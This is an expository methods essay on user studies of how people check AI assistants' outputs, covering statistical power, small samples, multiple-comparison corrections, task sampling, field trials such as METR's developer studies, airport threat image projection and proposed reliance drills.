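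Ratings are most useful alongside measures of behaviour. If two interfaces lead to similar catch and false alarm rates, and people find one much less tiring, that is a good reason to choose it. If people rate an interface as easier to check with but miss more errors with it, the ratings indicate a risk, because people will probably be happy to keep using it.

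## What twelve or twenty participants can and cannot show

A study of 12 participants can be large enough to show how people miss errors but far too small to show whether a new interface makes them miss fewer, even if it measures checking well. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to do both with Magentic-UI, the web-browsing assistant, in three successive studies of 12 participants each.

### From watching people to comparing interfaces

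Magentic-UI records its plan, actions and screenshots in a trace, and the team wanted to know whether people could use the trace to find errors. In a live study, employees of a large technology firm used the assistant for three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, saving a website's tuna appetisers to a file, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could steer the assistant and try again. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza attempts, 5 of 10 recipe attempts and 10 of 12 aquarium attempts.

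The team learned more from how people missed the errors than from these rates. In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The trace showed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but there were only two. Another participant noticed that the assistant was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw a result.

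For the next study, the team made three kinds of summary by hand. Flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. Citation was a short text with links to screenshots. Specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the live study, judged whether finished answers were correct. Each design came with two wrong answers and one right one. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

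| Design | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 390 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

Specification seems to have worked best, but each design had its own tasks. The wrong answers in Flowchart were about hikes in Yellowstone and a dog genome file, while those in Specification were about gyms near a park and near a museum. Perhaps errors about gyms are easier to spot. No analysis can separate the effect of the design from that of the tasks, and testing more people on the same tasks would not have helped.

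The scoring also differed between designs. "Insufficient information" counted as a correct verdict for both of Citation's wrong answers, but for only one of the two in each of the other designs. Rotating the nine tasks across the designs would have solved the problem without extra participants, although the team would have had to make 27 summaries by hand instead of nine.

Participants' explanations of their verdicts are useful despite this flaw. Six of the 12 said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. Designers can do something about this way of missing errors, whichever summary is best.

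The team then built a new interface around Specification that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. A green tick marked requirements that the agent had met according to its own trace, even if the trace was wrong. The baseline showed the trace without these additions. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. This time the researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and which tasks went with each.

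### Two judgements out of 48

In this controlled study, participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new interface and 72.9% with the baseline. That is 37 against 35 of 48 judgements. The average confidence ratings that the researchers report for each kind of verdict make it possible to work out where the two extra judgements came from:

| | Baseline | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised as wrong | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
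| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |

Participants caught the same number of errors with both interfaces. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from two false alarms with the baseline, and one participant could have raised both.

The difference in the *HANSEL* study was similarly small, with 19 of 28 wrong answers corrected against 17 of 28 (67.9% against 60.7%). A single trial changes such a percentage by 3.6 points, so the decimal place suggests more precision than the data have. Researchers should report the counts next to the percentages.

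Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report their results as standardised effects, which express the difference between two averages in standard deviations. (They use Hedges' *g*, which includes a correction for small samples.) By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Each effect has a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data:

| New interface compared with baseline | Effect | 95% interval |
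|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all trials | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when people recognised a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all trials | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, when people accepted a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study provides very little evidence about whether the interface makes people more accurate.

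According to the abstract, the new design reduced the time people spent finding errors. On average, they took 230 seconds to recognise a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 with the baseline, but each condition had only 13 such trials and the interval for the difference includes zero. The researchers acknowledge that their study had little statistical power, and they give intervals throughout, which many papers don't. Even so, the abstract's claim about speed is stronger than this evidence supports.

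The most worrying result is that people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale. The interval for this difference only just excludes zero. It is based on 11 trials per condition, and the calculation treats all 22 as independent, although some people contributed more than one. The comparison also includes only the errors that people missed, which may have differed between conditions. The results give intervals for nine effects, including this one. If the interface had no effect on anything and the nine were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one interval excluding zero.

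The finding is still plausible, because a column of green ticks could easily reassure people, and confidence also rose in the *HANSEL* study. It is worth testing in a larger study.

### How large a difference a small study can detect

The power of a study is its chance of finding a significant result when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. When every participant uses both interfaces, they can run a paired test, which looks at the difference between each person's two scores. The standardised effect is then the average of these differences divided by their standard deviation, and the smallest effect that *N* people can detect with 80% power is approximately

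2.8 / √*N*

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. In small samples the true figure is slightly higher, so the smallest detectable effect is about 0.9 with 12 participants and about 0.7 with 18. Detecting an effect of 0.5 takes 34 participants, and detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 200.

To see what 0.9 means for checking, consider a study like the one on Magentic-UI, in which each participant sees two wrong outputs with each interface. With so few wrong outputs, scores vary a lot by luck alone. A study with twelve participants would then have 80% power only if the new interface raised the catch rate from about 30% to 70%, which few interface changes are likely to do.

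Researchers can also calculate how many wrong outputs they need. If the catch rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number per interface is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 7.85 is 2.8 squared.

| Rise in the catch rate | Wrong outputs needed per interface | Participants, if each sees two per interface | Participants, if each sees four per interface |
|---|---|---|---|
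| 50% to 80% | 36 | 18 | 9 |
| 50% to 70% | 91 | 46 | 23 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 193 | 97 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many trials. The table treats all trials as independent, so its numbers are optimistic, especially the small ones.

The same formula shows why Kazemitabaar and colleagues couldn't settle whether their new data-analysis assistants helped people check. Participants needed 13 hints with the chat baseline and 8 with Stepwise, in 36 trials each. If no trial had more than one hint, participants needed a hint in 36% of baseline trials and 22% of Stepwise trials. The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to +35. If the true difference were 14 points, a study would need about 164 trials per assistant to detect it with 80% power. At two tasks per assistant, that is 82 participants instead of 18.

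This calculation simplifies several things. A trial could involve two hints, each person did two trials with each assistant, and the formula ignores the advantage of comparing people with themselves. Baseline and Stepwise also happened to be the two assistants furthest apart, so the true difference is probably smaller than 14 points, and detecting it would probably take even more participants.

What a small study can show depends as much on the outcome it measures as on the number of participants. The 14 participants in the *HANSEL* study were enough to show a difference in speed but not in accuracy. The researchers' statistical model estimated that participants saved 43 seconds, with a 95% interval of about 24 to 63. A time in seconds carries more information than a right-or-wrong verdict. People also saved time in most kinds of trial, whereas they could miss an error only when the AI's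 output was wrong.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no difference"

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the interfaces were equally good, but unsurprising data don't show that they are. In the controlled study of Magentic-UI, the catch rates were identical. With 24 wrong answers per interface, though, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −28 to +28 points, so people could catch many more errors with the new interface, or many fewer. In the *HANSEL* study, the interval for the difference on wrong answers runs from −18 to +32 points.

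Researchers who want to show that two interfaces are about equally good have to decide beforehand on the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. With a margin of 10 points and catch rates near 50%, they would need more than 190 wrong outputs per interface, even if the two catch rates came out exactly equal. If the interval extends beyond the margin, they should report the question as open. Finding no significant rise in missed errors does not show that an interface is safe.

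### Why significant results in small studies are too large

With 12 participants, a paired test gives a significant result only if the observed standardized effect is at least 0.64. If the true effect is 0.3, about one study in six will reach significance by luck, and each of those will report an effect more than twice the true size. Nonsignificant results are harder to publish, so readers see mostly exaggerated effects.

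Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, found a pattern of this kind at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They used a language model to extract statistics from papers published between 2019 and 2023, and found effect sizes they could compare in 599 papers. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, with a correlation of −0.24 for within-subjects designs and −0.29 for between-subjects designs. One explanation is exaggeration, and another is that some papers give effect sizes only for their significant results.

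Exaggerated effects also lead teams to make later studies too small. A team that assumes the true effect is 0.64 will conclude that 22 participants are enough for a follow-up. If the true effect is 0.3, the follow-up needs about 90. With only 22, it will miss the effect about three times in four, and the team may wrongly decide that the original finding was false.

### Why many questions need a correction

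Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real difference. With eight independent questions, the chance of at least one false positive is 34%, and with 20 it is 64%. Answers to questionnaire items tend to be correlated, which lowers these figures somewhat, but a longer questionnaire still makes a false positive more likely.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides .05 by the number of tests. The Holm correction gives the same protection but is less strict. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with .05 divided by the number of tests, the next with .05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. The five ratings in the *HANSEL* study show the difference:

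| Participants rated whether the tool | *p* | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| made the response easy to verify | .0013 | .01 | .01 |
| helped them understand how the agent got its answer | .0017 | .01 | .0125 |
| helped them revise a wrong response | .0045 | .01 | .0167 |
| was easy to learn and use | .0045 | .01 | .025 |
| helped them identify potential problems | .0127 | .01 | .05 |

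All five results are significant with the Holm correction, but with Bonferroni the last one, the rating most directly about finding errors, is not. Researchers should choose a correction before they see the data, because the choice can determine whether a result is significant.

The rating results in the data-analysis study are less certain. A Bonferroni correction for all 24 possible comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about .002, and only the greater feeling of control with Stepwise would remain significant. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by naming one main question in advance and presenting the rest as exploratory.

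### Tasks are a sample too

Researchers usually want to know whether an interface helps people find errors in general, but the errors in their study are a small sample of those people will encounter. In the controlled study of Magentic-UI, the 24 wrong answers per interface were four different answers, each judged by six people. They concerned an investment fund, a film, Apple's board of directors and the price of museum passes. A checklist of requirements may help a lot with one of these and not at all with another.

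More participants do not make up for having only four errors. The variance of the estimated difference between two interfaces, in squared percentage points, is roughly

*a*² / *T* + *b*² / *N* + 5,000 / *M*

Here *a* is the standard deviation of the interface's benefit from one error to another, and *b* is its standard deviation from one person to another. *T* is the number of different errors, and *N* is the number of people. The last term is the chance variation in yes-or-no results when catch rates are near 50%, and *M* is the number of wrong outputs that people judge with each interface. Recruiting more people shrinks the second and third terms but not the first.

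Assume that the benefit varies by 20 points between errors and by 10 between people, and that everyone judges half of their errors with each interface. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is then:

| Participants | Errors | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The same 4 for everyone | 18 points |
| 120 | The same 4 for everyone | 11 points |
| 1,200 | The same 4 for everyone | 10 points |
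| 12 | The same 16 for everyone | 9 points |
| 120 | 4 each, from a pool of 24 | 6 points |

Researchers learn more from 12 people who each judge 16 errors than from 1,200 people who each judge four. A session with 16 errors and a fair number of correct outputs is long, but researchers can avoid this by giving each person a few errors from a larger pool. Finding and testing the extra errors takes the researchers more time, but it takes no more of the participants' time.

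The real variation between errors is unknown in most studies. The silent defects in the coding study differed enormously in difficulty, but the benefit of an interface may not vary as much, and a study with four errors can hardly show whether it does.

### Mixed models

A mixed model is a statistical analysis that can take account of differences between people and between tasks at the same time. For verdicts that are either right or wrong, a typical one is

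log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = baseline level + interface effect + participant effect + task effect

where *p* is the chance of a correct verdict. The participant effect allows for some people being better checkers than others, so the model doesn't mistake eight trials by one person for eight independent pieces of evidence.

Researchers can model task as a fixed or a random effect. With a fixed effect, they estimate the difficulty of each task separately, and their conclusions apply only to those tasks. With a random effect, they treat the tasks as a sample from a larger population and estimate how much such tasks vary. To generalise about the interface, they also have to let its benefit differ from task to task. Otherwise, they assume that a benefit found on four errors would be the same on any others. Allowing for this variation usually widens the interval, which then reflects the uncertainty about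 other tasks.

The *HANSEL* study used a model with participant as a random effect and task as a fixed effect, so its results are about the eight tasks it tested. The new tool multiplied the odds of a correct answer by an estimated factor of about 2, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 7.6. Even on those tasks, then, the tool might nearly halve the odds or multiply them by more than seven.

A more complex model may not work with only four or eight tasks. That is too few to estimate well how much tasks vary, and the software may fail to find a solution or report that the variation is zero. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) mentions the difficulty of fitting such models to small samples as one reason evaluations of AI need their own statistical tools. Arawjo's tool gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

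In a very small study, a table of how many people caught each error in each condition is often more informative than a statistical model. It shows whether an advantage comes from one error or from all of them. Even if the new interface comes out ahead on all four errors in a study, the result could be due to chance, since four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

### How many participants studies usually have

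In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine (2016) reviewed all 465 papers from the 2014 conference. The most common number of participants was 12, the median was 18, and 70% of the studies that reported a number had fewer than 30. With outliers excluded, in-person experiments averaged 17 participants in within-subjects designs and 26 in between-subjects designs.

Newer figures are higher. In the papers that Ortloff and colleagues analysed, the median number of participants was 28.5 for within-subjects designs and 50 for between-subjects designs. These figures are not directly comparable with the older count, because they include online experiments and cover only papers with usable effect sizes. They still suggest that 12 participants is now fairly small for a study that tests a difference.

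These sample sizes are customary, but that doesn't mean they are large enough. Ortloff and colleagues cite a count that found a power analysis in only 5 of 519 experimental papers at CHI. In their own data, a mid-range within-subjects effect was about 0.5, which takes just over 30 participants to detect, and published effects are probably overestimates. In security research, *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) found that almost none of the studies it examined could have reliably detected a small effect, even if they had used all their participants for a single test.

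Caine calculates that a within-subjects study with 17 participants has a power of 0.49 for a large effect. But that figure fits an effect size of 0.5, which most researchers call medium. For an effect size of 0.8, the power is about 0.87. So the typical study of that time could find large effects but had about an even chance of missing medium ones.

### The case for small studies

Caine also argues that reviewers are wrong to reject a study just because the sample is "too small". A sample can only be too small for a particular purpose, such as detecting a difference of 10 points. Each participant adds information, though later ones usually add less than earlier ones, and there is no threshold at which a sample becomes large enough.

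A study with a dozen participants is likely to reveal common problems. As with screening runs, a problem that affects one user in five has a 93% chance of turning up among 12 participants, and one that affects one in ten has a 72% chance. One clear case is enough to show that a problem exists, provided the researcher recognises it. But a problem that none of the 12 has could still affect up to 22% of users.

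Small studies are also easier to repeat after each redesign. The three Magentic-UI studies involved 28 different people in all. In the live study, people changed their minds about what counted as correct, so the team decided to list the agent's assumptions. The probe study showed that a reasonable-looking process could hide an error, so the team built its new interface around requirements instead of a flowchart. If the team had used all 28 people in a single comparison of the original trace with the first alternative anyone thought of, it would have measured a difference only slightly better and learned much less about what to build.

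Small studies can also help explain quantitative results. Participants in the controlled study could use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Others checked the parts that were clearly right or wrong, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. A larger study that recorded only participants' verdicts would not have revealed either habit.

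Researchers also run small studies because specialists are hard to recruit, and because those who build something new often have no earlier results on which to base a power analysis. Both are good reasons, but they don't make a small study's comparisons any more precise. Such a study can show that six people trusted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, and how the interface encouraged them, but the same evidence can't show that one interface leads to fewer missed errors than another, or that half of all users behave this way.

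### From an exploratory study to a confirmatory one

A confirmatory study tests a hypothesis that the researchers fixed before collecting the data. The result about false confidence with Magentic-UI is a good candidate, and a follow-up could proceed like this:

1. **Choose one main outcome that every relevant trial can provide.** Average confidence in missed errors leaves out all the errors that people caught. A better outcome is the share of all wrong answers that people accept with a confidence of at least 5 out of 7.

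2. **Decide on the smallest difference that would matter.** The estimate from the small study is probably too high, so it is a poor basis for planning. The researchers might decide that a rise from 20% to 35% would be serious enough to change the design.

3. **Calculate the number of trials, then allow for people and tasks.** The formula for catch rates gives about 136 wrong answers per interface. If each participant judges four with each interface, that is 34 people. The researchers can then simulate data with plausible differences between people and errors, run the planned analysis on them many times, and see how often it finds the effect. The answer will usually be more than 34.

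4. **Use a pool of errors.** Two dozen would be a reasonable start, each appearing equally often with both interfaces.

5. **Write down the analysis.** The plan should cover the model, the exclusions, the correction for multiple tests and the point at which recruitment stops. Publishing it before the first session lets readers check that the researchers followed it.

6. **Use new participants and, as far as possible, new errors.** The original data suggested the hypothesis, so adding them to the new data would make the result look stronger than it is.

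A pilot for such a study should test the procedure: whether people understand the instructions, how long they take, and whether every error can be found. Its results are too uncertain to predict the effect. *What Do We Mean by "Pilot Study"* (2026) notes that other fields have formal definitions and reporting checklists for pilot studies, while human-computer interaction has hardly any. Even a short appendix on what the pilot tested and what the researchers changed afterwards would help readers.

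Researchers who can't run a larger study can still report what size of effect theirs could have detected. *Bloom* (2025), an exploratory study of a behaviour-change system built on a language model, does this. With 54 participants, it had 80% power to detect effects of 0.39 or more within people, but only effects of 0.78 or more between its two conditions. Readers can tell from these figures that finding no difference between the conditions is weak evidence that there is none, and other teams can use them to plan a large enough study.

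## Whether the results hold outside the study

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but the estimate still describes people doing prepared tasks under observation. To get a clean comparison, researchers simplify real work in ways that put some conclusions in doubt and leave others standing. The 2024 data-analysis study made all five of these simplifications:

| Simplification | Conclusions in doubt | Conclusions that survive |
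|---|---|---|
| Researchers choose or alter tasks so that the assistant fails | How often people meet and miss errors at work | Which interface helps people find errors like these |
| Researchers write the opening query | How many errors people prevent by asking better | How people check an output once they have it |
| Participants spend half an hour with each system | Habits, trust and fatigue that build up over weeks | How people get on with a new system |
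| Nothing depends on the result | Whether people bother to check | Whether they can find errors when they look |
| Participants come from one university or company | How common a behaviour is, and how other people would do | That the behaviour occurs, and comparisons among similar people |

When a study simplifies real use, its comparison between two systems holds outside the study only if the simplification affects both about equally. For example, the side panel for extra queries suited the participants in the 2024 study, who all wrote Python, but it might not help someone who can't read code.

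Short sessions can bias a comparison between two systems in either direction. An interface that makes people check because it is unfamiliar will look better after half an hour than after a month, while one that takes practice will look worse. Raees and Papangelis point out that most measures of reliance cover one-off interactions, although people may rely on an AI differently after using it a few times.

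### What developers do besides checking finished work

According to Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, research on overseeing AI consists largely of theory and of controlled studies with "mostly artificial verification tasks". To find out what people do at work, they interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used software agents, which plan and carry out programming tasks, at least once a week. They described four kinds of oversight:

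| Kind of oversight | Examples | In a study that starts from a finished output |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Listing what the agent must never delete; maintaining a file of standing instructions | Missing |
| Joint planning | Drafting a plan with the agent; splitting the work into small, testable pieces | Missing |
| Monitoring | Glancing at the agent's log; noticing that a run is taking too long | Missing |
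| Review afterwards | Reading the changed code; running tests | The whole task |

A study that plants the same errors in both conditions can't measure whether an interface prevents errors. Suppose better planning cuts the number of wrong outputs from 20 in 100 to 10, and people catch half of them either way. In real use, five errors would get through instead of ten, but researchers running this study would find no difference.

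The developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed code. Some judged the code by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof the code was right, skimmed the agent's summary, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer if the answers matched.

How closely the developers checked the agent's code depended on what it was for. One approved every line of serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Participants who are told to check everything don't make that decision themselves. A trial that ends with the first correction also leaves out the tedious work of reviewing the code again after each fix in case the agent has changed something else.

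These interviews show that the practices exist, but not how common or effective they are. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. Most delegated fairly small tasks, which may be why they rarely monitored an agent while it worked. The four categories also partly reflect the interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after a run.

Researchers could build some of these shortcuts into controlled tasks. They could test the first by giving participants a sound plan and code that departs from it.

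### What people say about checking

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. The sample matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. Seventy per cent thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. An open question asked whether people check its results, and if so, why and how. The researchers sorted the 890 usable answers, some of which fall into more than one of these groups:

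| What people reported | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checking at least sometimes | 669 | 75% |
| Checking rarely or never | 216 | 24% |
| Comparing the output with other sources | 226 | 25% |
| Checking when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know | 99 | 11% |

The last two shares could be too low, because people wrote their own answers and may not have mentioned everything they do.

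People said they checked when a topic was important, or when a mistake would embarrass them in front of a client or colleague. Those who didn't check often used AI only for trivial things, trusted it, or thought checking defeated the purpose of saving time.

The catch rate in a study where everyone has to check is likely to be higher than in everyday use, where people may not check every output. If people catch 60% of the errors in the outputs they check, but check only half of the outputs, they catch about 30% of all errors, though the true figure depends on which half they check. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check only when something looks suspicious will miss errors that are hard to spot, so silent failures are especially likely to go unnoticed.

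The survey has its own weakness because it relied on people to describe their own habits. Someone who rereads an answer and someone who looks up every source can both say that they check. A trial with software developers showed that people can also be badly wrong about their own work with AI.

### Letting people bring their own work

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoided engineered failures by using work that people had to do anyway. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers listed bugs to fix and features to add in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they wrote a description and estimated how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they were allowed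 to use AI.

The developers earned $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They wrote their own prompts, dealt with the AI's errors, and submitted the finished code to the real project, where another developer usually reviewed it.

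The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Screen recordings showed that they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, a trial with 96 engineers at Google. Engineers were about 21% faster at a set task with AI, although the confidence interval was wide. Becker and colleagues argue that results from set tasks are hard to apply to ordinary work because these tasks tend to be self-contained and need little background knowledge. But the two trials also differed in their tools, their software and how well people knew the software, so the realism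 of the tasks may not explain the difference in results.

METR's design doesn't include a list of the AI's errors, so researchers using it to study verification could measure how long the work takes but not what share of the mistakes people catch. The trial also compared working with AI to working without it, rather than comparing interfaces.

### Who and what goes missing

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported these changes in the time that tasks took when AI was allowed:

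| Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks AI probably saved developers more time than they suggest. Some people refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't easily say how long each task had taken.

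Withholding tasks from a study can change the measured effect of AI. For example, if a developer has ten one-hour tasks and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest, it saves 20% of the total time. If the developer withholds three of those four tasks, AI saves only 7% of the time on the remaining seven. The post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) gives METR's overall estimate as a 6% speedup, which rises to 20% under deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers.

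Task selection had already affected the first trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

In May, METR (2026) also published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR doubts that the gains were so large, partly because developers in its first trial had overestimated the time saved by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

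Researchers comparing two AI interfaces could randomly assign each of the participants' own tasks to one of them. Nobody would have to work without AI, which should reduce selection bias. But someone would still have to examine all the finished work to find the errors participants missed.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Researchers can plant errors in real work, which lets them control the errors while still observing people do their jobs. Airports do this with threat image projection, a system that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the security officer presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without the inserted image. The fakes also make threats appear more often, which helps officers stay alert to real ones.

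Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They used 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security, to check whether catching fakes predicts catching real items. An officer whose catch rate for fakes was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

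Officers found 79% of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the fakes. The fakes can therefore help distinguish better checkers from worse ones, but officers would find a smaller share of real threats.

It takes many fakes to measure how well one person catches them. Officers had to see about 100 before 70% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between them rather than chance. Fakes appeared in 2.9% of images, so each officer had to inspect roughly 3,400 bags. By the final six months, the number of fakes needed had grown to 189, probably because rising catch rates led to a ceiling effect.

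Some fakes are also easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 images and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system had placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag. Officers could learn to look for signs of a fake instead of signs of a weapon. Users of an AI assistant could do the same if the planted errors had a recognisable style.

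### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose similar tests for people who use AI at work. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes the AI give bad advice and sees whether the user rejects it. One of their examples is a medical practice where AI drafts replies to patients' emails:

1. **Decide how to impair the AI.** The error should be small but medically important. Someone can edit the draft by hand or instruct the model to make a mistake.
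2. **Assess the risk.** The email system blocks any draft that contains a planted error, and doctors can suspend drills when a message is urgent.
3. **Run the drill.** About one draft in a thousand contains a planted error. A doctor who tries to send it has failed the drill.
4. **Look for harm.** The organisation corrects any consequences and debriefs the doctor. It also watches for stress, excessive distrust of the AI, and people switching to AI tools that nobody monitors.
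5. **Correct over-reliance.** The first response is a warning. Training or changes to the way people work follow if the problem persists or is widespread.

Hunter and colleagues would run drills only in a separate training environment if a false answer could do serious harm before anyone stopped it, as in nuclear command. This is safer, but people may behave differently there.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) similarly recommends that companies developing AI measure how reliably human reviewers catch problems in the work of AI agents. It cites airport screening and clinical laboratories, which have to process real patients' samples alongside test samples whose results are known but not disclosed to them.

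Hunter and colleagues give no evidence that drills work. They suggest a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills. The closest evidence comes from companies that send employees fake scam emails. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) report a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees. They found that training people at the moment they fell for a fake email didn't make them more resistant, and could even make them more susceptible. Employees' reports of suspicious emails did help the company detect new attacks quickly.

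*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) reports that other studies have produced conflicting evidence on whether such training helps, and cites research on the fatigue and mistrust it can cause. These findings are a reason to be cautious about using drills to change behaviour, but they matter less if the aim is only to measure how many errors people catch.

A drill with planted errors provides little evidence about any one person. If it took 100 planted errors to judge a doctor, as it does for airport officers, the doctor would have to handle about 100,000 emails at the suggested rate of one error per 1,000. Pooled results from a whole department would be informative much sooner. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that one would have solved better alone. A single failure doesn't prove this, because the doctor might have made the same mistake without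 AI.

### What identical failures make possible

Kazemitabaar and colleagues accepted artificial tasks because they gave every participant the same need to check and correct the assistant. This is the main argument for laboratory tasks, and a sample-size calculation supports it. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70% takes 91 wrong outputs per interface. If an assistant used for real work makes an error in one output in ten, participants would have to handle about 1,820 outputs across two interfaces, and someone else would then have to check them all for missed errors.

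The errors would also differ between the interfaces, so one interface could look better just because its users got errors that were easier to catch. Anthis and colleagues could compare the effects of different error rates only because they controlled which outputs failed. METR lists returning to set tasks among its options for future trials.

This argument supports comparisons between interfaces, but not estimates of how many errors people catch at work. The argument is weaker for an interface that helps mainly by getting people to check at all.

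Laboratory and field studies can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Researchers can design a controlled comparison of interfaces around the errors and checking shortcuts found in records of real work. They can then try the better interface in normal work, planting a few errors under the same safeguards as a drill, and pool the results from all its users.
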